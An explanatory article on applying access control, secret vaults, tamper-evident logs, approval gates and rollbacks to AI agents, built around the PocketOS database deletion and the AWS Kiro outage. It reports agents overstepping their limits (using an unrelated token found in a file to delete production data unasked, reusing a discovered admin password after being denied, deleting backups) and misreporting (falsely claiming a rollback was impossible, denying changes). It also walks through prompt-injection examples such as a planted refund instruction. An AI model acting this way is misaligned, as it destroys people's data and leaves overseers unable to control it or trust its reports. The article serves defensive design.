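# Securing AI agents with role-based access control, secret vaults, tamper-evident logs, approval gates and rollbacks

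## The five controls in software operations, and what changes when an AI agent is the actor

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on other software. Depending on the tools its operator connects, it can edit files, change database records, restart cloud servers or move money. Ordinary programs do these things too, and their operators have worked for decades to keep a single fault or intruder from wrecking the system. They rely largely on five controls. Roles limit what each account may do, and vaults hold the passwords and keys. Tamper-evident logs record what happened and reveal whether anyone has altered the record. Approval gates hold a risky change until someone allows it, and rollbacks undo changes that turn out badly.

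Companies now apply the same controls to agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. On May 1, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on adopting agents. In its announcement, CISA (2026), a US agency in the group, listed privilege escalation (an account gaining rights nobody meant it to have) and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

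### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund order 1182, which never arrived. The agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe the same sequence for the two companies' models.

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. One entry is a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount.
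2. The model responds with a tool call, a short block of structured text that names the refund tool and fills in order 1182 and $40.
3. The harness reads the block and sends a request to the shop's payment company, along with the key that proves the request comes from the shop.
4. The payment company moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the harness adds to the conversation and sends back to the model.
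5. The model either produces another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or writes the reply that the customer sees.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." Until step 3 there is only text, and no money has moved. This leaves room for an enforcement point, where a program outside the model checks the call against a set of rules and allows or refuses it. Surapani and colleagues want this check at every tool call, including calls that only read data, instead of one broad grant of access when the agent starts. Security engineers call this older principle complete mediation.

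Where a tool runs affects where the check can go. For web search and some other tools, Anthropic's servers run the tool and usually feed the result to the model before the operator's code receives anything. A check inside the operator's harness comes too late for those calls.

### How operations teams ship and repair software

DevOps is the practice of using automation to connect software development with operations. A developer proposes a change and a colleague reviews the code. An automated pipeline builds the program and tests it in a staging environment, a copy of the real system that no customer uses. The pipeline then deploys the program to production, the live system. Staff monitor it and restore the previous version if it fails. NIST, the US standards institute, puts control gates between these phases in its reference model. These gates are technical or organisational checks that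 a change must pass before it moves on.

Google's *Release Engineering* describes Rapid, the company's release system. Rapid takes the code at a known revision, compiles it, runs the tests and makes the build available for a canary, a small trial in production. It logs the result of each step. Role-based lists determine who may perform which action on a project. The speed of a rollout depends on the risk. The rollout of a large public service may start on one cluster of machines and expand exponentially, while a rollout to sensitive infrastructure may take several days.

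All five controls developed around a process in which people decide what a change contains before the pipeline runs. A reviewer reads the code, and the pipeline then ships only that code.

### Roles, permissions and separation of duties

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to jobs instead of to people. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the formal model. It has a set of users, a set of roles and a set of permissions, where a permission is approval to perform some operation on some object. Two relations connect them:

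- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, which lists the roles that each user holds
- PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, which lists the permissions that each role carries

A user *u* may exercise a permission *p* only if some role *r* links them, meaning that (*u*, *r*) is in UA and (*p*, *r*) is in PA. The full model adds sessions, in which a user can activate some of their roles and has only the permissions of those roles.

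A small company might have three roles. A developer may edit code and deploy it to staging. A release manager may deploy to production. An auditor may read the logs. Ana is a developer, Ben is a release manager, and Chloe is both a developer and an auditor. Chloe can edit code and read logs, but she cannot deploy to production because neither of her roles allows it. If Ana takes over Ben's job, an administrator changes her role instead of changing her permissions one at a time.

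Ana should also give up her old role, because separation of duties requires that no one person hold enough authority to commit a fraud or a serious error alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues write this rule as a set of roles and a number *n*, and forbid any user to hold *n* or more roles from the set. With the set {developer, release manager} and *n* = 2, nobody can both write a change and ship it. A looser version lets someone hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session. For example, a cashier who is also a supervisor must drop the cashier role before approving corrections to the cash drawer.

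Both versions serve least privilege, which means giving each principal (any person, agent or service whose authority the system recognises) only the permissions its current task needs. Least privilege limits the blast radius, the most damage that one mistaken or hijacked action could do, but it does not prevent mistakes.

The shop might want its support agent to refund up to $50, and only on orders belonging to the customer in the conversation. Enforcing that with roles would require a separate role for every customer. Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it, checks attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy, so each decision can take into account the refund amount and the order's owner. However, roles make it easier for an administrator to see who has which permissions, since under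 attribute rules the answer may depend on facts that change by the minute.

Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being. They noted that the definition could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" but left these out for simplicity.

### Secrets, logs, approvals and rollback

Programs also have to prove their identity. Each usually has a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and logs in with a secret (a password, key or token that gives access to whoever holds it). Secrets leak easily because developers paste them into code and forget them, so NIST's model includes a scan for leaked credentials while the pipeline builds the program. To reduce the risk, a vault encrypts secrets, controls which accounts may use them, and can replace or revoke any secret that leaks.

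A vault protects a secret only until it hands the secret over. That risk is tolerable when the recipient is a deployment script that engineers have read, but it is greater with an agent, because anything that enters the model's working text can come out in a message or a tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes leaked secrets from the coding agent Devin among its 11 case studies of real attacks, and classifies the leak as a failure of least privilege and of control over where information flows. The usual remedy is a credential proxy. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and network, and a program outside the sandbox adds the secret to each outgoing request. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes a stricter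 design called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved the specific operation, and then performs it on the agent's behalf.

Audit logs record who did what and when, which is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. Google's release process, for example, leaves an audit trail showing that the tests passed on the exact code being released. A log has little value as evidence if an intruder can edit it unnoticed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry typically carries a cryptographic fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. This technique detects changes but does not prevent them, although vendors often call such logs immutable.

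An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Operations teams differ on how much of the approval to automate. NIST says automated controls "should support, not replace, manual release authorization," while some Google teams deploy every build that passes all its tests. The difference is smaller than it appears because a colleague has already reviewed almost every code change at Google.

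Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a bad change. For a software release this is fairly easy, because the old version still exists. Google labels each package with a unique hash, so an operator can specify exactly which one to reinstall. But reinstalling the old program does not recall the emails that the faulty one sent or reverse its payments. Those effects need a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one, such as a refund after a wrong charge.

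| Control | In software operations | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and least privilege | A service account with fixed permissions | An agent identity, tied to the person it acts for |
| Secrets and vaults | A secret that the pipeline fetches from a vault | A credential proxy that adds the secret outside the sandbox |
| Tamper-evident log | A log of deployments | A record of tool calls, their arguments and their results |
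| Approval gate | Approval of a change before release | Approval of an action before it runs |
| Rollback | A return to the previous release | Undoing actions, or offsetting those that nobody can undo |

Engineers can build everything in the right-hand column, but even the simplest row needs some care. A valid token shows which agent sent a refund request, but not whether anyone entitled to ask for that refund did so. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of principals: the user, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the service at the end. Each time authority passes from one layer to the next, it can grow beyond what the user meant to give.

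The larger problem is that no one has reviewed an agent's actions in advance, because the model composes them as it runs. In their survey, Zhou and Zhang trace three difficulties to this. They argue from constructed workflows and the designs of recent systems, so they explain how authorization can fail for an agent but not how often it does.

### The plan is incomplete when the operator grants permission

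An agent often learns what it needs only after it has started. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records on the company's own machines or upload them to a hosted analysis service. Even if both options produce an equally good report, uploading the records discloses them to another company.

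Now imagine an administrator who works out exactly which permissions the upload route needs and grants nothing more. By the usual standard this is perfect least privilege, and it still gives away more than the task required. The survey puts the point in a formula. Let Π_q(*g*) be the plans that reach goal *g* with at least quality *q*, let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π uses, and let *G* be the permissions the user has granted. The agent should look for

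π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

and if the search finds no such plan, it should ask for a specific extension, settle for a reduced result or seek clarification. Least privilege then depends on the choice of plan as well as on the role.

Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing agents with phone apps. An Android app has a largely fixed purpose. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect, only a request in ordinary language. Their example is an instruction to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track code and bugs. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of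 the same issue, the policy should change. Wiping the agent's memory first is secure but throws away useful work. But if the agent keeps its memory, the new policy has to be written while that memory contains untrusted text from the web page.

A standing role has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it will be too broad for nearly all of them. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permission in stages. The agent first gets a limited right to look around, then uses a plan that fits its existing permissions if there is one, and makes a separate request for anything more. Progent, a system that checks tool calls against a policy, already requires approval before its policy can widen. Granting permission this way interrupts the user more often, and the survey lists reducing repeated approval requests among its open problems.

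### Text can steer an agent without having any authority

In the refund example, the agent looks up order 1182 and reads the delivery notes before it calls the refund tool. Someone has written in the notes that support staff should also refund order 1190. The model receives the customer's request and the notes as text in one conversation, and it may follow both. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. If the model follows the notes, the harness sends a well-formed request with a valid key, and the payment company has no reason to refuse it.

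Filtering out all such instructions would break the agent because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents often need to take instructions from what they read. A tool's documentation is supposed to change how the agent uses the tool, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may sensibly decide to read another that the first depends on. They separate harmful instructions from useful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a comparable problem with scripts from other sites, and manage it because they can identify the address each script came from and confine the script. For agents, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and confinement inside the model is at best probabilistic. Training a model to resist unauthorised requests does not solve the problem either, because even if it correctly refuses 99% of them, an attacker can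 search for the remaining 1%.

A program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf has long been called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, even though the user didn't, and the billing records were lost.

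Every access check in this story worked. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that directory, and it was. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, but no way to indicate which one it was using for which file. Role-based control has the same weakness, because it checks who is making the request but not whose wishes the request serves. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content from a tool takes effect with the human user's authority.

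Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but a user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This remedy transfers only partly to agents. The compiler wrote its statistics and debugging output at separate points in the code, so a programmer could attach the correct capability to each. A language model has no such separate points, so something outside the model has to keep the sources apart. CaMeL, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, does this by separating planning from data processing and using an interpreter to track where each value came from before a tool call runs.

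A system that tracks the origin of each value also needs a rule about what each source may decide. In the report example, the user has authorised delivery to a partner contact, and the agent may rely on a trusted company directory to identify that contact as Alice. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. However relevant the document is to the task, it has no authority to add a recipient. Limiting a source to short answers does not help much. If the agent needs to know whether a draft is approved for release, a one-word answer from the wrong source can lead it to send confidential data outside the company.

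### Effects can outlast the approval

A deployment has a fairly clear end, but an agent's work may be half finished in several places when the permission behind it changes. Zhou and Zhang mention a sub-agent that keeps going after the main agent has changed its plan, a stored copy of data that survives the loss of access to the source, and a queued message whose approval someone has since withdrawn. Checking the original tool call doesn't prevent any of these problems.

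This can happen even when each part behaves correctly, as when agents share a limit. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The known fix from distributed computing is a reservation. Before buying, an agent checks a shared record and claims the single permitted purchase in one indivisible step, so a second agent finds nothing left to claim.

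Timeouts are harder to handle. When an agent sends an order and gets no reply, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Ordinary programs attach an identifier to the order and resend it unchanged, so that the shop can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead form a new plan, such as splitting the order in two or using a different tool. The identifiers then no longer match, and the shop processes the retry as a new order.

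Withdrawing an approval prevents less the further the action has progressed. Revoking access to a data source stops future reads but does not remove what the agent has already copied. Revoking the agent's credential does not cancel a request that another company has already accepted. Only that company can cancel it, and some services offer no way to cancel a request or even check what happened to it. If the request was a purchase, the survey recommends treating the item as possibly bought and keeping the money for it reserved in the budget until someone confirms the outcome, although this may delay legitimate work. A refund can offset a duplicate purchase, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a confidential report to the wrong reader.

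## A coding agent deletes a company's production database (PocketOS, April 2026)

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted it. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Neither account of the incident mentions an attacker or a prompt injection, which is typical of the harm agents have done so far. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogued reported incidents and found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations.

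PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X the next day, and Railway published its own on April 28. Crane and Railway agree on how the deletion happened but disagree on what happened to the backups and whether PocketOS could have limited the permissions of the agent's token.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence.

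1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch.
2. It did not stop to report the problem. It set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a service's data. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool.
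4. It sent a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the name of an operation (`volumeDelete`) and the ID of a volume.
5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Only Railway's server enforced access controls on this route, and the token permitted the deletion. As with the compiler in Hardy's story, no access check malfunctioned.

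On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up since the backup were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

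### The missing backups

Crane reported that deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could retrieve anything newer.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway reports that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS was running again with all its data. Besides the backups that customers configure, Railway keeps "disaster backups" off site for all customers, in case a data centre fails. The agent's request had also set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record removes the records that belong to it. This made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage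 their services.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from the old backup for the two days it took Railway to recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. So most of the two days passed before the restoration began. Neither Cooper nor Abdelwahab said which copy the recovered data came from.

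Both sides had a stake in the story, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Press reports can't replace their accounts. Leib's article, for instance, wrongly describes Cursor, another company's editor, as Railway's own. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after checking them against more detailed sources.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed rules it had violated and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this reply as a confession.

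The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question that presupposed a mistake, and models can produce plausible explanations that don't match the process that led to the action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents may write what appeases the user. The explanation also misapplies a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, because a request to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent's claim that it guessed about staging is the only available explanation for how a staging task reached a production volume, and neither company has confirmed it.

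Agents' reports have been wrong in other cases. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback then restored the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes thousands of trials in which small open models worked on test databases. In at least a fifth of the trials where agents did damage, they gave no usable report, usually because they reached the turn limit before writing one. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change.

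Repeated trials are a better guide to behaviour than one agent's explanation. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave agents an account with limited permissions. The agents came across the password in 106 trials of the main experiment and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had denied a request. These rates may not hold for a much larger model such as Opus 4.6. But the pattern resembles what happened at PocketOS, where an agent met an obstacle, found a credential with broader permissions and used it. Anthropic had observed some increase in "overly agentic behavior" when Opus 4.6 operated computers, though not enough to change its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

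### Why a token for web domains could delete a database

Railway offers four kinds of credential for its API. They differ mainly in where they work, as Railway's *Public API* sets out.

| Credential | Where it works | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Personal scripts |
| Workspace token | One workspace, usually a team's | Shared automation |
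| Project token | One environment of one project, such as staging | Deployments |
| OAuth token | Whatever the user agrees to share | Apps acting for a user |

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf without the user's password. Railway's OAuth tokens expire after an hour, and the user picks which workspaces or projects to share.

The token at PocketOS was an account token, so it could do anything its creator could do. A project token for staging would not have worked on production, so Crane went too far in writing that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited rights, and that none could be restricted by environment. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the token more access than it needed.

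The reply is also too generous, because none of the three tokens a user could create in the dashboard was limited to managing web domains, which was the agent's job. If the domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable credential was a project token for production. Such a token works in only one environment, but Railway's documentation lists no restriction on what it can do there. The agent might well have deleted the same volume with it.

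Railway restricted people more finely than it restricted tokens. In its guide to securing a project, Railway describes an Editor role that can deploy software and change settings but cannot delete services or the project. An account token has the same rights as the person who created it, and a founder usually has full rights. On Railway's forum, someone replying to mariocodesforfun pointed out that tokens inherit their user's access, which suggests a workaround of creating a second user with a limited role and giving the agent that user's token. In the same thread, another customer asked for read-only tokens to use with AI agents.

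A well-chosen role for the agent would not have been enough while the agent could still reach the other token. When an agent uses someone else's credential, the server applies that credential's permissions, and Kaya and colleagues note that limiting the agent's own identity cannot prevent this. PocketOS would also have had to keep the token off the machine or behind a credential proxy, much as Claude Managed Agents keep credentials outside the sandbox.

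### Approvals and logs

Railway asks for confirmation in its dashboard before deleting a project, and holds many other changes there as a draft for the user to review before deployment. The API had no such step. Its original users were deployment scripts, which cannot respond to a prompt halfway through a run.

Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His examples included typing the volume's name and confirming by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this requirement, because an agent that can send a deletion request can include the name. Confirming by text or email works only if the agent cannot access the user's messages. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated, none of the five models they tested caused harm when a user had to confirm actions. However, the user was simulated and approved only what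 the task required. Real people tire of prompts, which is why Claude Code sends most of them to an automated reviewer.

A second approval gate could have sat inside Cursor, before the request left PocketOS's machine. According to Crane, Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He does not say whether he had allowed the agent to run commands without asking. Tom's Hardware had found no statement on the matter from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

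A complete log might have settled this. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the incident from an insurer's point of view, lists the records a solid claim would need, including the prompts, the agent's tool calls, the credential access logs, the approvals and the state of the backups. Railway's own log covers only its side of the incident. According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, entries record a time, an event, the affected project and an actor, which can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated systems. Agents have no separate type, so a deletion made with a founder's token would presumably appear as the founder's own act. Railway keeps these entries for only 48 hours on its cheapest plans.

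### Soft deletion

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but schedules its erasure for later, so the owner can cancel in the meantime. When somebody deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the API operation that the agent called erased the volume immediately.

Railway closed the gap within a week. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay appears to be firm, which matters because it would be of little use if a second request could cut it short. When a customer asked for immediate removal of a volume in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot answered that nobody, including staff, could shorten the delay.

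Kaya and colleagues' trials show how much an undo of this kind can recover. The database Apache Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. With the default settings, agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra in 62 of 432 trials, and the snapshots restored all of them. ClickHouse, another database, lets users restore a dropped table for eight minutes but has no such undo for emptying a table or deleting rows. On ClickHouse, recovery reduced the number of trials with losses from 68 to 18, and only because the researchers began it within seconds.

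Railway's fix has a similar gap. In May 2026, a customer reported in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones, where the contents are erased but the volume is kept.

### Which change would have been enough

| Control | On the agent's route | Elsewhere | Enough by itself? |
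|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and least privilege | Token with all of its creator's rights | Narrower tokens, and roles for people | Yes, if the token could not delete production volumes |
| Secrets and vaults | Long-lived token in a file | OAuth sign-in, with no token on disk | Yes, unless the agent found another token |
| Tamper-evident log | Ordinary log, with no actor type for agents | Nothing stronger in Railway's documentation | No |
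| Approval gate | None at the API | Confirmation and review in the dashboard | Yes, if the agent could not give the approval |
| Rollback | Immediate deletion | 48-hour window in the dashboard | Yes for the data, but not for the interruption |

The 48-hour soft-deletion window was the most dependable of these because it required no preparation by PocketOS. A better token or hiding place would also have prevented the interruption, but only if PocketOS had foreseen a danger it did not know about. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so he would have had almost two days to cancel the deletion. Railway already had the mechanism for soft deletion.

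### Keeping backups apart from the data

A backup helps only if it survives the event that destroys the original, so it gives no protection against a request that deletes both. Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." A customer, tlonny, had raised the danger on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, fearing that they might accidentally wipe production and lose the backups too.

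Storing the backup as an object separate from the volume gives some protection. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups in a container independent of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can restore them to a new one. But if the same credential can delete both objects, an agent can delete the volume and then the backup with a second request.

Agents do make that second request. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to tidy up a production database by removing everything not on a list of tables, and the list omitted a backup copy of the orders. On three common databases, the agents followed the instruction literally and permanently destroyed protected rows in 81 to 83% of trials, typically by deleting that copy. In another task, agents had to free disk space and often dropped the backup because it was the easiest space to reclaim.

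A backup therefore needs its own permissions as well as its own storage. In February 2026 another coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its automated snapshots on Amazon's cloud. DataTalks.Club got its data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Kaya and colleagues point out that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

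Customers cannot plan around a backup that only the provider can see. Railway's guide for PostgreSQL database users, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, does not list the off-site disaster backups among its layers of protection. It says that only off-site exports of the database survive if someone deletes the project or volume, and it recommends practising a restore to learn how long it takes and how old the copy is.

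In the guide's own example, a scheduled job exports the database every night to a storage bucket inside the same Railway project. This protects the export if the volume is deleted, but probably not from an agent holding an account token, because that token carries its owner's rights over the bucket too. The guide also allows exports to storage outside Railway, which is safer if the agent cannot reach any credential for it and the nightly job can add files but not delete them.

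## An agent acts with its operator's permissions (AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025)

The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had meant it to use. Four months earlier, an agent at Amazon had reportedly caused an outage using the permissions of the engineer it was working for. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use to track their spending. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, and Amazon quickly published a rebuttal.

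### The two accounts

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. Employees also described an outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

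Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and called the AI's involvement a coincidence. It wrote that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon has since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

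Amazon's blog post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* reports that a spokesperson later said this event took place elsewhere within Amazon. The denial therefore does not rule out an outage in another division.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because the newspaper's explains why the deletion was attempted and Amazon's explains why it succeeded. Amazon is right that a role with excessive permissions is dangerous with any tool. But an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written the deletion into it, whereas Kiro reportedly came up with the deletion itself. To call the AI's involvement a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that an engineer working by hand was about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon says it has seen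 no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has provided no data for an independent analysis.

AWS wrote a postmortem for internal use, and public statements leave out the details that would settle the dispute: whether the engineer approved a request from Kiro to delete the environment or had turned off such prompts, and how unusual the engineer's role was. Correcting the role solves the problem if only that role was misconfigured. But if agents routinely received their operators' permissions, an agent could cause a similar outage through a correctly configured role, because some engineers need permission to delete environments.

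### Three ways to identify an agent

Suppose Ben, the release manager from the earlier example, asks an agent to repair a billing service in production. Ben's role allows him to delete environments, and the agent decides to delete one. Whether the deletion succeeds depends partly on whose identity the agent uses.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses Ben's login. The permission check allows the deletion because Ben's role permits it, and the log records that Ben deleted the environment. An administrator cannot allow Ben to delete environments while forbidding his agent to, because the system cannot tell them apart. Blocking the agent also locks Ben out. The Financial Times' sources described an arrangement much like this.

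Alternatively, the agent can have its own service identity, with a role that lets it read logs and restart servers but not delete anything. The permission check then uses the agent's role and refuses the deletion. However, the log records only the agent's identity, so if ten engineers share the agent, it does not show which of them gave the instruction. An engineer with few permissions could also ask the agent to do something they are not allowed to do themselves, which is the confused deputy problem again.

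A delegated token names both Ben and the agent, and states what the agent may do for him and until when. The check can then require the action to fall within three sets of permissions at once:

allowed = *P*(Ben) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *S*

Here *P*(Ben) and *P*(agent) are the permissions Ben and the agent hold through their roles, and *S* is the scope of the token. If the agent's role excludes deletion, the check blocks the request even though Ben could delete the environment by hand. If a junior engineer uses the same agent, that engineer's limits apply too.

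| Arrangement | What the permission check sees | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Ben | Ben deleted the environment |
| Service identity | The repair agent | The repair agent tried to delete the environment |
| Delegated token | The repair agent, acting for Ben on this task | The repair agent, acting for Ben, tried to delete the environment |

OAuth, the standard behind one of Railway's credentials, has a token-exchange extension that supports this kind of delegation. But Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth scopes, such as permission to read files, don't specify the task's purpose, which documents it concerns or when it ends. Another extension adds details of a specific transaction. Someone still has to turn "repair the billing service" into a list of permitted operations, and if the repair requires recreating the environment, the list has to include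 deletion.

Better identification mainly helps against people who claim authority they don't have. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Users sign each message with their own key, and the agent's software has a service token that never counts as a user. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message, so a document presented as coming from the owner gains none of the owner's permissions. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the models that completed the full evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and with it no attack succeeded. But the design does not cover owners who take destructive actions that their permissions allow, and the Cost Explorer outage was closer to that case than to an impersonation.

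According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS previewed separate identities for agents, along with rule checks on them, in December 2026, a year after the outage.

### Passing authority to sub-agents

Ben's agent might start a sub-agent to search the logs. If it passes on its own token unchanged, the sub-agent also receives permission to restart servers, which it does not need. The agent should instead pass on a token that only allows reading those logs. If the sub-agent delegates in turn, the scopes should satisfy

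*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂

where *S*₀ is what Ben granted and each later scope contains no permission missing from the one before.

This rule exists because an intermediary cannot give away authority it never had. If a sub-agent could widen its token, the service at the end of the chain could not be sure that a valid token reflected Ben's wishes. An attacker who hijacked the sub-agent by planting an instruction in the logs could also use it to obtain more permissions. Under the narrowing rule, the hijacked sub-agent can still misuse its access to the logs, but it cannot restart a server. An agent that needs more than its token allows has to request a new grant from someone entitled to give it.

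Surapani and colleagues use the term authority drift for permissions that become broader, longer-lived or harder to trace as they pass down the chain. This can happen without an attacker. The main agent may give a sub-agent only a partial summary of the task, and the sub-agent may then use a credential that identifies its software but not the user. Adding a tool can also cause drift. If an administrator approves an agent to read a calendar and someone later connects it to email, its access grows even though nobody has deployed new code. The review recommends a fresh approval or a new scope when this happens.

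Macaroons are tokens that enforce the narrowing of permissions by design. Any holder can add restrictions, such as a deadline, a limit on uses or a permitted recipient. Each restriction becomes part of the token's cryptographic signature, so a later holder cannot remove it. The restrictions have no effect unless the service that receives the token can interpret them.

### Peer review and what DORA found

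In DevOps, peer review enforces separation of duties by requiring a colleague to approve a code change before release. The development platform records the approval. An engineer who runs commands directly on a production system bypasses this process, and so does an agent with the same access.

The Stack noted that Amazon's announcement of "peer review for production access" didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The rule could mean that a colleague approves Ben's access for an afternoon, before the agent has written any commands, and never sees the deletion. It could also mean that a colleague approves each change, so the deletion would have to wait until someone had read it.

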